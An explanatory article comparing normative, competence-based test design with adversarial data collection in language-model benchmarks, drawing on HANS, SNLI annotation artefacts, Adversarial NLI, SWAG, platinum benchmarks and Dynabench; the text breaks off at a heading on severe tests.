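# Normative evaluation and adversarial data collection: two ways to choose the questions in an AI benchmark

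## How the questions in a benchmark are chosen

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well computer systems do a task, compare systems and track progress over the years. Each item in a benchmark consists of a question and a label, which is the answer that counts as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items on which the system's answer matches the label.

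A benchmark score depends on the questions as much as on the system being tested. Some researchers want benchmarks to consist of problems that any competent system should solve, regardless of how current models do on them. Others collect problems because a particular model got them wrong. The debate took shape around 2020 in research on language, and much of it concerned a single task.

### Natural language inference

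Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The text is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced one of the datasets at the centre of the later argument, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, wrote its hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three more captions: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

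- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Even with sentences this plain, the label depends on conventions. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by having both sentences describe one photograph. They also had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, which gave each of those pairs five labels, including the writer's. They treated a label as correct if at least three of the five people chose it. About 98% of these pairs had such a majority, but all five people agreed on only 58%.

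Researchers train a system on one part of a dataset and test it on another. SNLI, for example, has 550,152 labelled pairs for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. The split is usually random. It prevents a system from scoring well by memorising answers, but it doesn't remove quirks that run through the whole dataset, because those appear in both the training and test sets.

### Why high scores stopped convincing people

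One such quirk was the word "not". A crowdworker who has to contradict a caption can do it quickly by negating it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give a typical example from SNLI. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and the contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers had much less reason to write "not" when they needed an entailment, so the word became a clue to the label, and models learned it. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives a counterexample. "The man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", but a model that relies on the word "not" will call the pair a contradiction.

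Gururangan and colleagues named these accidental patterns annotation artefacts and measured how well they predicted the labels. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Since NLI is about the relation between two texts, a classifier without the premise should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which scores 34% on SNLI. The classifier scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%. Words other than negations also helped predict the label. "Sleeping" was associated with contradiction, because most of the captions describe people doing something, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and both resemble words in the example in the workers' instructions.

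No single word explains the result. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, measure the strength of a clue as the share of hypotheses containing a word *w* that carry a label *l*:

p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

The value is 0.93 for "Nobody" and contradiction in their portion of SNLI, yet the word occurs in only 592 of roughly 134,000 hypotheses. There were many clues, each of them rare, which makes them hard to remove by hand. Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't help either. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to three language models, and a classifier that saw only the resulting hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones.

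Models that see both sentences may not rely on the clues in a dataset, so Gururangan and colleagues checked by dividing the SNLI test set into items that their premise-blind classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the model relied on the clues, though items without a giveaway word might also be harder for unrelated reasons.

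McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support that shortcut and only 261 contradict it. The researchers used templates to generate a test set called HANS, with 30,000 simple sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. For instance, it wrongly predicts that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge". Four models with high MultiNLI scores were almost always right where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, they mostly scored under 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT, a Google model that was then among the best available, got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. The failures became less severe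 when McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, which suggests that the failures came at least partly from the original MultiNLI training examples.

As this evidence came in, headline scores kept rising. The best-known leaderboard was GLUE, which averaged results on nine language tasks, including MultiNLI. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance on GLUE. Crowdworkers practised on 20 examples of each task and then labelled up to 500 test items. Five workers labelled each item, and their majority answers scored 87.1 on average. The best system scored 83.9 in May 2019, and by early July a system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

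That result was weaker than it sounds, partly because it concerned only the average. On MultiNLI itself, people had still been about four to five points ahead in May. Linzen also points out that the comparison is arguably unfair to people, who relied on their general grasp of language, while the models had learned each dataset's patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples. GLUE also came with a small diagnostic set of NLI items that experts had written to cover particular features of language. On this set, Wang and colleagues put the models of that same summer at 0.42 and people at 0.80, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect.

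Both could be true because of the random split. Any correlation in the training set will hold approximately in the test set, so a system that has learned it scores well. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) surveyed 69 papers on weaknesses of this kind, 38 of them from 2019 alone, and concluded that test data from the same distribution as the training data cannot expose them.

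All these models are long obsolete. The best models tested in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) scored 80 to 90% on some NLI benchmarks. The scores from 2018 to 2020 matter now because they led researchers to look for a better way to choose items.

### Sampling, competence and failure

The traditional way is to sample questions from a source without selecting them for what they test. Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, consists of questions that people typed into Google's search engine. SNLI also counts, because although crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses on request, nobody kept or rejected them according to what they tested. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, say natural sources are appealing because they take little effort to use and make the builder less likely to leave out something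 important. But questions to a search engine reflect what users think it can handle, and NLI premises rarely occur naturally with matching hypotheses. When crowdworkers supply these pairs instead, they produce many repetitive, easy cases.

A builder can instead decide what a competent system must get right and write questions that test it. HANS is an example, since anyone who understands English knows that it matters who did what to whom. Linzen proposed making such tests a regular part of how the field measures progress, and called this normative evaluation.

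The remaining option is adversarial data collection, in which the builder picks a model, called the adversary model, and includes questions because that model got them wrong.

Tests of competence and tests built from failures can look much alike, since both contain items that defeated the models of their day and both need labels that a competent person would accept. They differ in whether an item would still be in the set if the model had answered it correctly. HANS would contain the same sentences even if BERT had scored 100% on the swapped subjects and objects. A set built from an adversary's failures would have excluded any item the adversary answered correctly.

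The two methods differ in whether models' answers determine which items are included, not in motive. McCoy and colleagues picked their shortcuts because they expected models to have learned them, and that expectation shaped every template, but no model's answer determined whether a given sentence was included. By contrast, the hard portion of SNLI that Gururangan and colleagues separated out consists of ordinary SNLI items, each included only because a classifier got it wrong.

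Some benchmarks combine the two methods. For SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, Wang and colleagues invited other researchers to propose tasks, ran a BERT-based system on the candidates and dropped those that were too easy for it. But a question within one of the remaining tasks would have stayed whether or not BERT answered it correctly. The choice of items in a benchmark can therefore be neutral even when the choice of tasks depends on one model's weaknesses, so both are worth checking.

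### Writing, filtering and altering

Researchers have several ways to turn a model's failures into a test, and they do not name them consistently. Bowman and Dahl, for example, use "adversarial filtering" for nearly all of them, though the procedures differ enough to deserve separate names.

In adversarial data collection, people write new items while a model answers them, and the items it gets wrong go into the test. The writers see each answer and can try again, so the items are shaped by that model's responses. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known dataset built this way, whose test includes only those failures whose labels other people had confirmed.

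In adversarial filtering, an algorithm takes an existing pool of material and discards whatever a model handles easily, so no such exchange is needed. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for a multiple-choice task in which a system reads part of a video's description and picks the most likely continuation from four. One ending is real, and the wrong ones were selected from 1,023 candidates that a language model generated for each description. Classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as length and choice of words, were applied to distinguish the real ending from the generated ones. In each round the algorithm replaced wrong endings that the classifiers identified easily with others that they misclassified, until their accuracy had dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then checked the remaining items. People could solve 88% of the finished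 items, and the NLI models of the day fewer than 60%. By May 2019, Nangia and Bowman noted, BERT was scoring higher than individual expert annotators on SWAG.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, filtered whole items instead of wrong answers. Their algorithm repeatedly divides the dataset at random, trains simple classifiers on one part and has them predict the labels of the rest. Each item receives a predictability score:

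predictability = correct predictions for the item / all predictions for the item

The algorithm removes the items with the highest scores, then repeats the process on what remains. Applied to SNLI, it cut the training set from about 550,000 items to 182,000, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. Gururangan and colleagues had warned that such cuts can create new artefacts. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral items, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Rescoring after each cut partly addresses this problem, because the next round can detect a clue that the previous cut created. It does not address their other concern, that easy items also contain real inferences (such as that a dog is an animal), which are lost along with the artefacts.

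A third technique takes an item that the model already answers correctly and makes a slight change that should not affect the answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) did this with SQuAD, a benchmark in which the system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. One question was which quarterback had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the model correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

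They produced such sentences mostly by rule. A program changed key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. The average score of sixteen published models on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75 to 36.

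Linzen distinguishes attacks of this kind from normative evaluation because they look for a particular system's weaknesses, while a normative test describes how any system should behave. Jia and Liang's experiment falls on both sides of this distinction because they ran it in two versions. In the main one, AddSent, they tried up to five approved sentences on the model and kept whichever produced the worst answer. In the other, AddOneSent, they added one approved sentence at random, so the model's answers had no effect on which items were included. One strong system scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, 46.9 with the random sentence and 34.2 with the worst one. Most of the drop therefore occurred without selecting for failure, which accounted for only about 13 points. People's scores fell less, from 92.6 to 89.2 in AddOneSent and 79.5 in AddSent. Jia and Liang attributed much of the drop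 in AddSent to ordinary mistakes, because when several groups of people answer versions of the same question and only the worst result is kept, at least one group will probably have made a mistake.

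## The case for testing what a competent system should do

Linzen's argument for normative evaluation begins with how people learn language. Linzen estimates that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. T5, the Google model that led the SuperGLUE leaderboard when Linzen was writing, had trained on about 130 billion. It averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, just under the 89.8% of untrained human annotators. Yet on carefully constructed sentences, models of this family still made mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as ignoring word order. Linzen worried that leaderboards favoured systems that absorb the statistics of one dataset over systems that handle new sentences the way people do.

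Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards but change what their scores measure. A single score lets one group build a test while another group, with more computing power, works on raising the score, and Linzen thought this division of labour could be productive. Under the proposal, all systems would train on the same moderately sized body of text, and would also compete after training on smaller portions of it. The questions would come from normative evaluation, in which experts write controlled sets of items that "capture our intuitions about how an agent should perform the task" and make them hard to solve with shortcuts that ignore how language works. Experts cost more than crowdworkers, but Linzen expected a considerable gain in quality.

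Linzen argues for normative tests without rejecting adversarial data collection. The contrast Linzen draws is between normative tests, which are not meant to fool any one system, and attacks on a trained model, such as Jia and Liang's. Separately, Linzen cites Adversarial NLI and SWAG as approaches that may keep crowdworkers from resorting to shortcuts, and recommends that researchers keep exploring such approaches "in parallel". A year later, Bowman and Dahl argued against adversarially built benchmarks, and they objected to expert-written ones too.

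Researchers had written tests of this kind before. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern presented in 2012, a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to, and the sentences come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. In the other sentence of the pair, "small" replaces "big", and "it" is the suitcase. A system that always answers "the trophy" will get one of the two wrong.

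Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method based on software testing, in the same year as Linzen's paper. Its users list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and write three kinds of test for them: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the answer (such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline), and changes that should shift the answer in a known direction. Bowman and Dahl cite CheckList and HANS as evidence that systems at the top of leaderboards can fail dramatically on simple cases.

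### Building a controlled test

HANS came out a year before Linzen's proposal but fits most of it, so it is a good example of how to build such a test.

The benchmark's builder starts with a rule that a competent system must follow. For HANS, the rule is that entailment depends on a sentence's structure as well as its words. McCoy and colleagues identified three shortcuts that break this rule but would still work well on ordinary NLI data. Each shortcut assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis of a certain kind.

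| Shortcut: the premise entails... | Pair where this is right | Pair where this is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The artist and the student called the judge" / "The student called the judge" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 4% |
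| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" / "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 16% |

For each shortcut, the researchers wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcuts overlap, because every complete unit is also an unbroken run of words and every run is made from the premise's words, so the researchers made sure that no pair written for a broader shortcut also fell under a narrower one. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

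The builder then varies one thing at a time, so that a wrong answer has few possible explanations. "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain exactly the same words, but only the first entails "The actor paid the judge". If a system calls both pairs entailments, the cause can't be vocabulary, length or topic. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) applied the same principle by rewording math problems without changing the mathematics. Among the 34 models tested, smaller ones lost 9 to 11% in accuracy, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained comparatively stable.

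Even when a test changes only one thing, a system may find the answer some other way. "The student read the book" does not entail "The book read the student", but a system could get this right just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. They also tried to avoid items that a system would fail for an irrelevant reason. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but it's arguably unfair to expect a system to get this right if its training data only contained "believe" followed by a noun. So they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in all the relevant constructions.

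People have to take the test as well. McCoy and colleagues paid 200 crowdworkers to label a sample of HANS and discarded the answers of 105 who missed at least one of ten trivial control questions. The other 95 averaged 76%. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%. Crowdworkers had scored 92% on MultiNLI in Nangia and Bowman's study, so HANS is harder for people too, and some of its constructions are known to mislead readers. For example, after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people answer that Jerry played the violin.

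The crowdworkers' 76% accuracy on HANS seems low for a test of what any competent system should get right, but their errors had a different pattern from the models'. The crowdworkers were right on 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments, while the models were right on nearly all the entailments and hardly any of the non-entailments. The crowdworkers' mistakes therefore apparently didn't come from using the three shortcuts HANS tests for.

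Linzen adds that nobody should train a system on the test itself. Even a carefully built test may contain accidental patterns, which a system can learn by training on it. The system still has to learn what the task is, but it should learn that from a separate dataset. The models that McCoy and colleagues tested, for example, had learned NLI from MultiNLI.

Finally, results should be broken down by phenomenon. BERT scored 98% on the HANS templates where the shortcuts work and 12% on those where they fail. Its average over all thirty templates was about 55%, which on its own looks like guessing on a test with two labels. Accuracy also varied widely among the templates where the shortcuts fail. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither that the doctor resigned nor that the lawyer danced. BERT was correct about half the time on the first and never on the second.

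Researchers still use HANS in this way when they study how to rid models of shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS, but only 9.5% on the non-entailments in the lexical-overlap group. Training it to discount shortcuts detected by the researchers' method raised the 9.5% to 54.3%, with large differences between training runs. The overall HANS score rose by only 11 points, to 63.8%, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the change. Linzen complained that GLUE's breakdowns had received far less attention than its headline score, and suggested other headline scores that would reward a large gain in one category despite small losses elsewhere.

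### Is HANS itself adversarial?

Later papers often call HANS adversarial. Madaan and colleagues describe both HANS and Adversarial NLI as adversarial datasets, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) describes HANS as "created adversarially". The label is partly fair, because McCoy and colleagues had evidence that models would pick up the shortcuts HANS tests. In the MultiNLI training set, 1,274 examples support the subsequence shortcut and 72 contradict it. For the constituent shortcut, the counts are 1,004 and 58.

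But HANS would contain the same items however the models had answered. A procedure that kept only the items models got wrong would have discarded nearly all of the half where the shortcuts give the right answer. The restriction on verbs even helped the models.

"Adversarial" has two meanings here. HANS was designed to go against habits that a training set encourages, and Adversarial NLI to go against the answers of particular models. Any system trained on the same data can pick up the same habits, so HANS is a reasonable test even for models built after it.

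About one in nine of the MultiNLI examples that bear on the lexical-overlap shortcut contradict it, compared with half in HANS. Because of this selection, low accuracy on HANS is good evidence that a model uses a shortcut, but not an estimate of how often the model will go wrong on ordinary text.

### Cleaning old benchmarks until a perfect score is possible

Benchmark builders can test whether models do what a competent system should without writing new items. Many old benchmarks are full of easy questions, but some of the questions or labels are faulty. Once leading models score around 95%, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on the benchmark and move on to something harder. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, suspected that this habit was hiding real mistakes by the models. They took questions from fifteen such benchmarks,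 cleaned them to make a score of 100% attainable, and called the results platinum benchmarks. The questions cover mathematics up to high-school level, simple logic, tables, reading comprehension, pronouns and pictures.

To find the faults, the researchers gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model missed. They corrected the label if only the label was wrong, and removed questions that were themselves faulty, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten stalls of cows and later divided some new cows among "the twenty stalls". They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, leaving 3,000. More than half of the removals, 352, were questions about pictures. These came in matched pairs, and the researchers rejected a pair if either picture was ambiguous. The other fourteen benchmarks lost about 10% of their questions.

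This procedure has a bias. The researchers relabelled all the picture questions, but they rechecked other questions only when at least one model didn't give the expected answer. An ambiguous question could therefore stay in if every model happened to give that answer. Models' answers had no influence on whether sound questions stayed in, so platinum benchmarks are still much closer to normative tests than to adversarial ones.

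Vendrow and colleagues then tested 24 models available in January 2025. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, cleaning the benchmark reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark. Every model still missed at least one of the 274 remaining problems. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen benchmarks, but it missed five of the 195 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on those, with three errors. In one of these questions, somebody who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

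Some failures were stranger. Given a word problem about how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded it up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. The researchers generated more problems of this type and found that the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the answer was prime. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

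All these models are now well behind the best. The strongest evidence on 2026 models comes from a similar clean-up of a much harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of programming tasks from real software projects and checks each solution with hidden tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 of its public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Whenever they revised an instruction, a second engineer had to complete the task from the new text alone, without seeing the original or the reference solution, which is a stricter check than asking people whether a question looks clear. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Each of the four it failed was solved by at least one other leading system.

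Dan and colleagues argue that a test is still useful when the best systems score 99% on it. Most systems in use are not the best, and the weakest one they tested scored 87.2%. Comparisons of cost and speed also make more sense when every task is solvable. And if all recent systems can do a task, a new product that fails it probably has a fault worth investigating.

Very simple failures had not disappeared by 2026 either. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested one of OpenAI's leading models of January 2026 on problems with exact rules, and tried every problem up to a given size instead of taking a sample. The score, which Sato calls the zero-error horizon, is the largest size at which the model has still made no mistakes:

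horizon = max{*n* : the model solves every problem of size *n* or smaller}

One task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-5.2 was right on all strings of up to four digits but got 11000 wrong, so its horizon was 4. When checking whether brackets were balanced, it was reliable up to ten characters but accepted an unbalanced string of eleven. In multiplication its horizon was 126, because it gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. The model had to reply with only the answer and had no calculator, which is not how most people use it. But the version that reasons step by step also often misjudged brackets in OpenAI's web interface. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with stronger models.

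Sato points out that these failures resemble adversarial examples, except that nobody constructed 11000 to confuse a model. It is a small, ordinary case that an exhaustive test was bound to include.

### Experts test what experts study

Bowman and Dahl accept that experts' tests have been crucial for defining new tasks and are useful for diagnosing particular failures, but they object to using these tests as the main measure of progress. If researchers write the questions, the research community directly controls the data used to judge its own systems. Researchers may then concentrate, intentionally or not, on phenomena that are already widely studied. Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of language in its domain, so that a clear improvement on it carries over to any other sound test of the same task.

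HANS doesn't meet that standard, because models can get better at it without getting better at NLI in general. When McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new HANS-style pairs, scores on HANS generally became very high. But on MultiNLI itself, BERT barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, and SPINN, a model that uses the grammatical structure of each sentence, fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

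One reply is to take the list of phenomena from outside the field, so that the people who build language systems aren't the only ones deciding what matters. Bowman and Dahl mention two groups that have tried this. They think the direction is worth pursuing, but they doubt that suitable lists exist for most tasks, or that the lists are thorough enough to turn into datasets.

Platinum benchmarks suggest a better reply, which is that experts don't need to guess in advance what will go wrong. It's hard to imagine an expert on arithmetic or language proposing a test of whether models round up whole numbers when the answer is prime. Vendrow and colleagues found that failure by reading mistakes on a broad set of ordinary questions, and only then generated controlled items to confirm it.

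The objection is strong against an average over expert-written items, because the average depends on which phenomena the experts included and how many items they wrote for each. It hardly affects the result for a single phenomenon. A system that concludes from "The judge called the lawyer" that the lawyer called the judge has made a serious mistake, whatever else the test leaves out. Linzen's insistence on breaking results down by phenomenon therefore answers much of the objection. His main disagreement with Bowman and Dahl is over whether normative tests should supply the headline number, as he wanted.

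### Training for a known test

Developers can also easily target a published rule when they train a model. In the retraining experiment, adding pairs equal to about 8% of the original training data was enough to turn most of the failures on HANS into successes. The models might have learned that structure matters, or only how to handle thirty templates.

McCoy and colleagues tried to find out by leaving six of the templates out of the added training data and testing the models on those six. The results were mixed. BERT did well on unfamiliar sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", even though the two words call for different answers. But when the researchers left out the passive sentences labelled entailment, BERT scored 0% on them. The added data still contained passive sentences labelled non-entailment, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a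 new one, that a passive premise never entails anything.

They also tried a different dataset, with a new vocabulary and with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS does not cover. Retraining helped BERT a great deal on the short sentences and a little on the long ones, so some of what it had learned went beyond the templates.

Linzen's ban on training with the test items is harder to enforce now that companies train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects behind SWE-Bench Pro, including the original fixes, were public before the models they tested came out. They could stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, but they could not rule out that the model had memorised it in training.

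A more practical defence is to write new items to the same specification. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports on GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who can solve them. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Many of the best models showed little sign of this.

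Training that makes a system follow a stated rule everywhere serves the purpose of a normative test. Training becomes a problem when the system improves only on the test itself. Withheld templates and new items can check for this, and normative tests are well suited to such checks because a stated rule or a template can produce as many new items as anyone needs.

### What a pass and a failure show

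If McCoy and colleagues had published only the 15,000 HANS pairs on which the shortcuts give the right answer, all four models would have appeared to understand sentence structure almost perfectly. A pass is evidence that a system follows a rule only if the test includes items on which the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer. Even then, a pass rules out only the shortcuts that the test's builder thought of.

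The number of items limits the conclusion as well. Suppose that a system gets all *n* items right and that the items are a random sample of the problems it will face. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A perfect score on 100 items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. A system that fails 1% of the time would still get a perfect score more than a third of the time. Vendrow and colleagues make the same point about the smallest platinum benchmark, which has 100 questions. Templates add to the uncertainty, because 1,000 sentences from one template are much less informative than 1,000 independent ones.

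Sato's exhaustive tests avoid the sampling problem, but only for one exact wording of the question. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly multiplied all numbers up to 15 when Sato wrote the questions in the form "13*7=". When Sato told it that it was a calculator and asked it to "compute" the product, it made a mistake with 13. A larger model in the same family had horizons from 26 to 43, depending on which of five wordings Sato used. For critical uses, Sato recommends trying several wordings and relying on the lowest result.

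When a model appears to fail a question, the first thing to check is whether the failure is real. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently failed on every attempt. In the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 such cases to a faulty question, a wrong reference answer or a grading error. In one case, the grading program gave the model no credit for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

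Once the item and the grading have passed inspection, a single failure refutes the claim that a system always follows the rule under those conditions, but it does not show that the system is incapable of following it. BERT scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects in HANS, though earlier research had found that it did well on a task that requires telling the subject of a sentence from the object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had this information and that MultiNLI had not taught it to use it for inference. The failure may also not be a property of the model's design. According to Linzen, BERT's sensitivity to word order in NLI varies widely with the random settings at the start of its NLI training and with the order of the training examples.

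The form of the wrong answers can help narrow down the cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 42 to 1 × 21, perhaps because it confused the problem with 2 × 21, and Sato takes this as a sign that it had memorised parts of the multiplication table. Qwen2.5-32B made its first error on 34 × 29, answering 1,006 instead of 986. The last digit is right and the difference is exactly 20, which looks more like a carrying error by a system that can apply the method.

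## The case for collecting examples that defeat a current model

Even a careful normative test only rules out the shortcuts that its builder thought of, and adversarial data collection is meant to get past that limit. Its fullest defence is by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, which describes a web platform for collecting such data. The argument has four premises:

- Fixed benchmarks saturate quickly.
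- People who can see a model's answers will find weaknesses that no designer foresaw.
- Items that the model already gets right teach researchers little.
- One confirmed failure is enough to refute a claim that a system is always reliable.

### Fixed benchmarks wear out

According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), researchers took about 18 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about six years to surpass people on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. They took only about a year to surpass people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Each saturated benchmark needs a replacement, which takes time to build and may not last much longer.

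Adversarial data collection makes replacing a benchmark's questions routine. Once new models answer most of the collected questions correctly, people start another round of writing questions to defeat those models. Meta AI claimed that such a process "cannot saturate".

That is true at most of the process, because each round produces a fixed set of items that later models can master like any other benchmark. The process also depends on writers continuing to find failures, which gets harder. In an earlier question-answering project cited by Kiela and colleagues, writers needed more time for each successful question when they faced stronger models. Kiela and colleagues expected that expert linguists would become essential.

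Changing the test also makes it harder to compare results over time. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers already use a new test set every year and accept that scores from different years aren't comparable. They recommend testing models on all earlier rounds and on good fixed benchmarks, because a model that does well on the latest round may have got worse at something the older tests cover.

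### Weaknesses nobody foresaw

McCoy and colleagues had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could write HANS. A crowdworker facing a live model doesn't need a theory, because they can write something, see the model's answer and try something else. Meta AI compares this to an oral exam, in which a student who has only memorised facts will struggle with follow-up questions. In one of its examples, a restaurant reviewer calls the tacos "to die for" and says it "stinks" that they can't come back soon. The review is positive, but a model that relies on individual words may classify it as negative.

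Experimental evidence suggests that writers adapt to the model they are writing against. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either against a model or with no model present. A sample of questions written without a model included 148 beginning with "when" and 220 beginning with "who", while an equal-sized sample of questions that fooled BERT included 50 and 159. In smaller samples of 100 questions, 7 of those written without a model required reasoning about numbers, compared with 18 of those written against BERT. Writers who faced a different model, ELECTRA, showed no such shift towards numbers. The researchers suggest that BERT was better at questions about dates and people, and that writers noticed this and switched to other kinds of question.

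The same incentive can make the data narrower, because a writer who earns a bonus each time the model fails has good reason to reuse a trick that works. Some writers in the study asked about the passage as a string of text, despite instructions not to. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage.

Ordinary questions can also reveal surprising failures. Vendrow and colleagues found the odd rounding of prime numbers by reading a model's mistakes on such questions. But adversarial writing lets people follow up a suspicion at once, while a fixed test reveals only the failures that its items happen to trigger.

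### Paying for failures instead of successes

If a model gets 90% of ordinary items right, 900 of every 1,000 new items will only confirm what it can already do. Kiela and colleagues report that an SNLI item cost about $0.50 to write and check, a MultiNLI item $0.64 and an Adversarial NLI item about $1. At 90% accuracy, a researcher collecting SNLI-style items would spend about $5 for each one the model gets wrong. At 99%, the cost would be $50. Adversarial items also become more expensive as models improve, because more attempts to fool the models fail, but the writers can at least try to target the models' weaknesses.

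This is a good argument for anyone who wants to collect failures. But the other items are still needed to estimate how often a model is right, and they may also be useful for training.

### Severe tests and claims of safety

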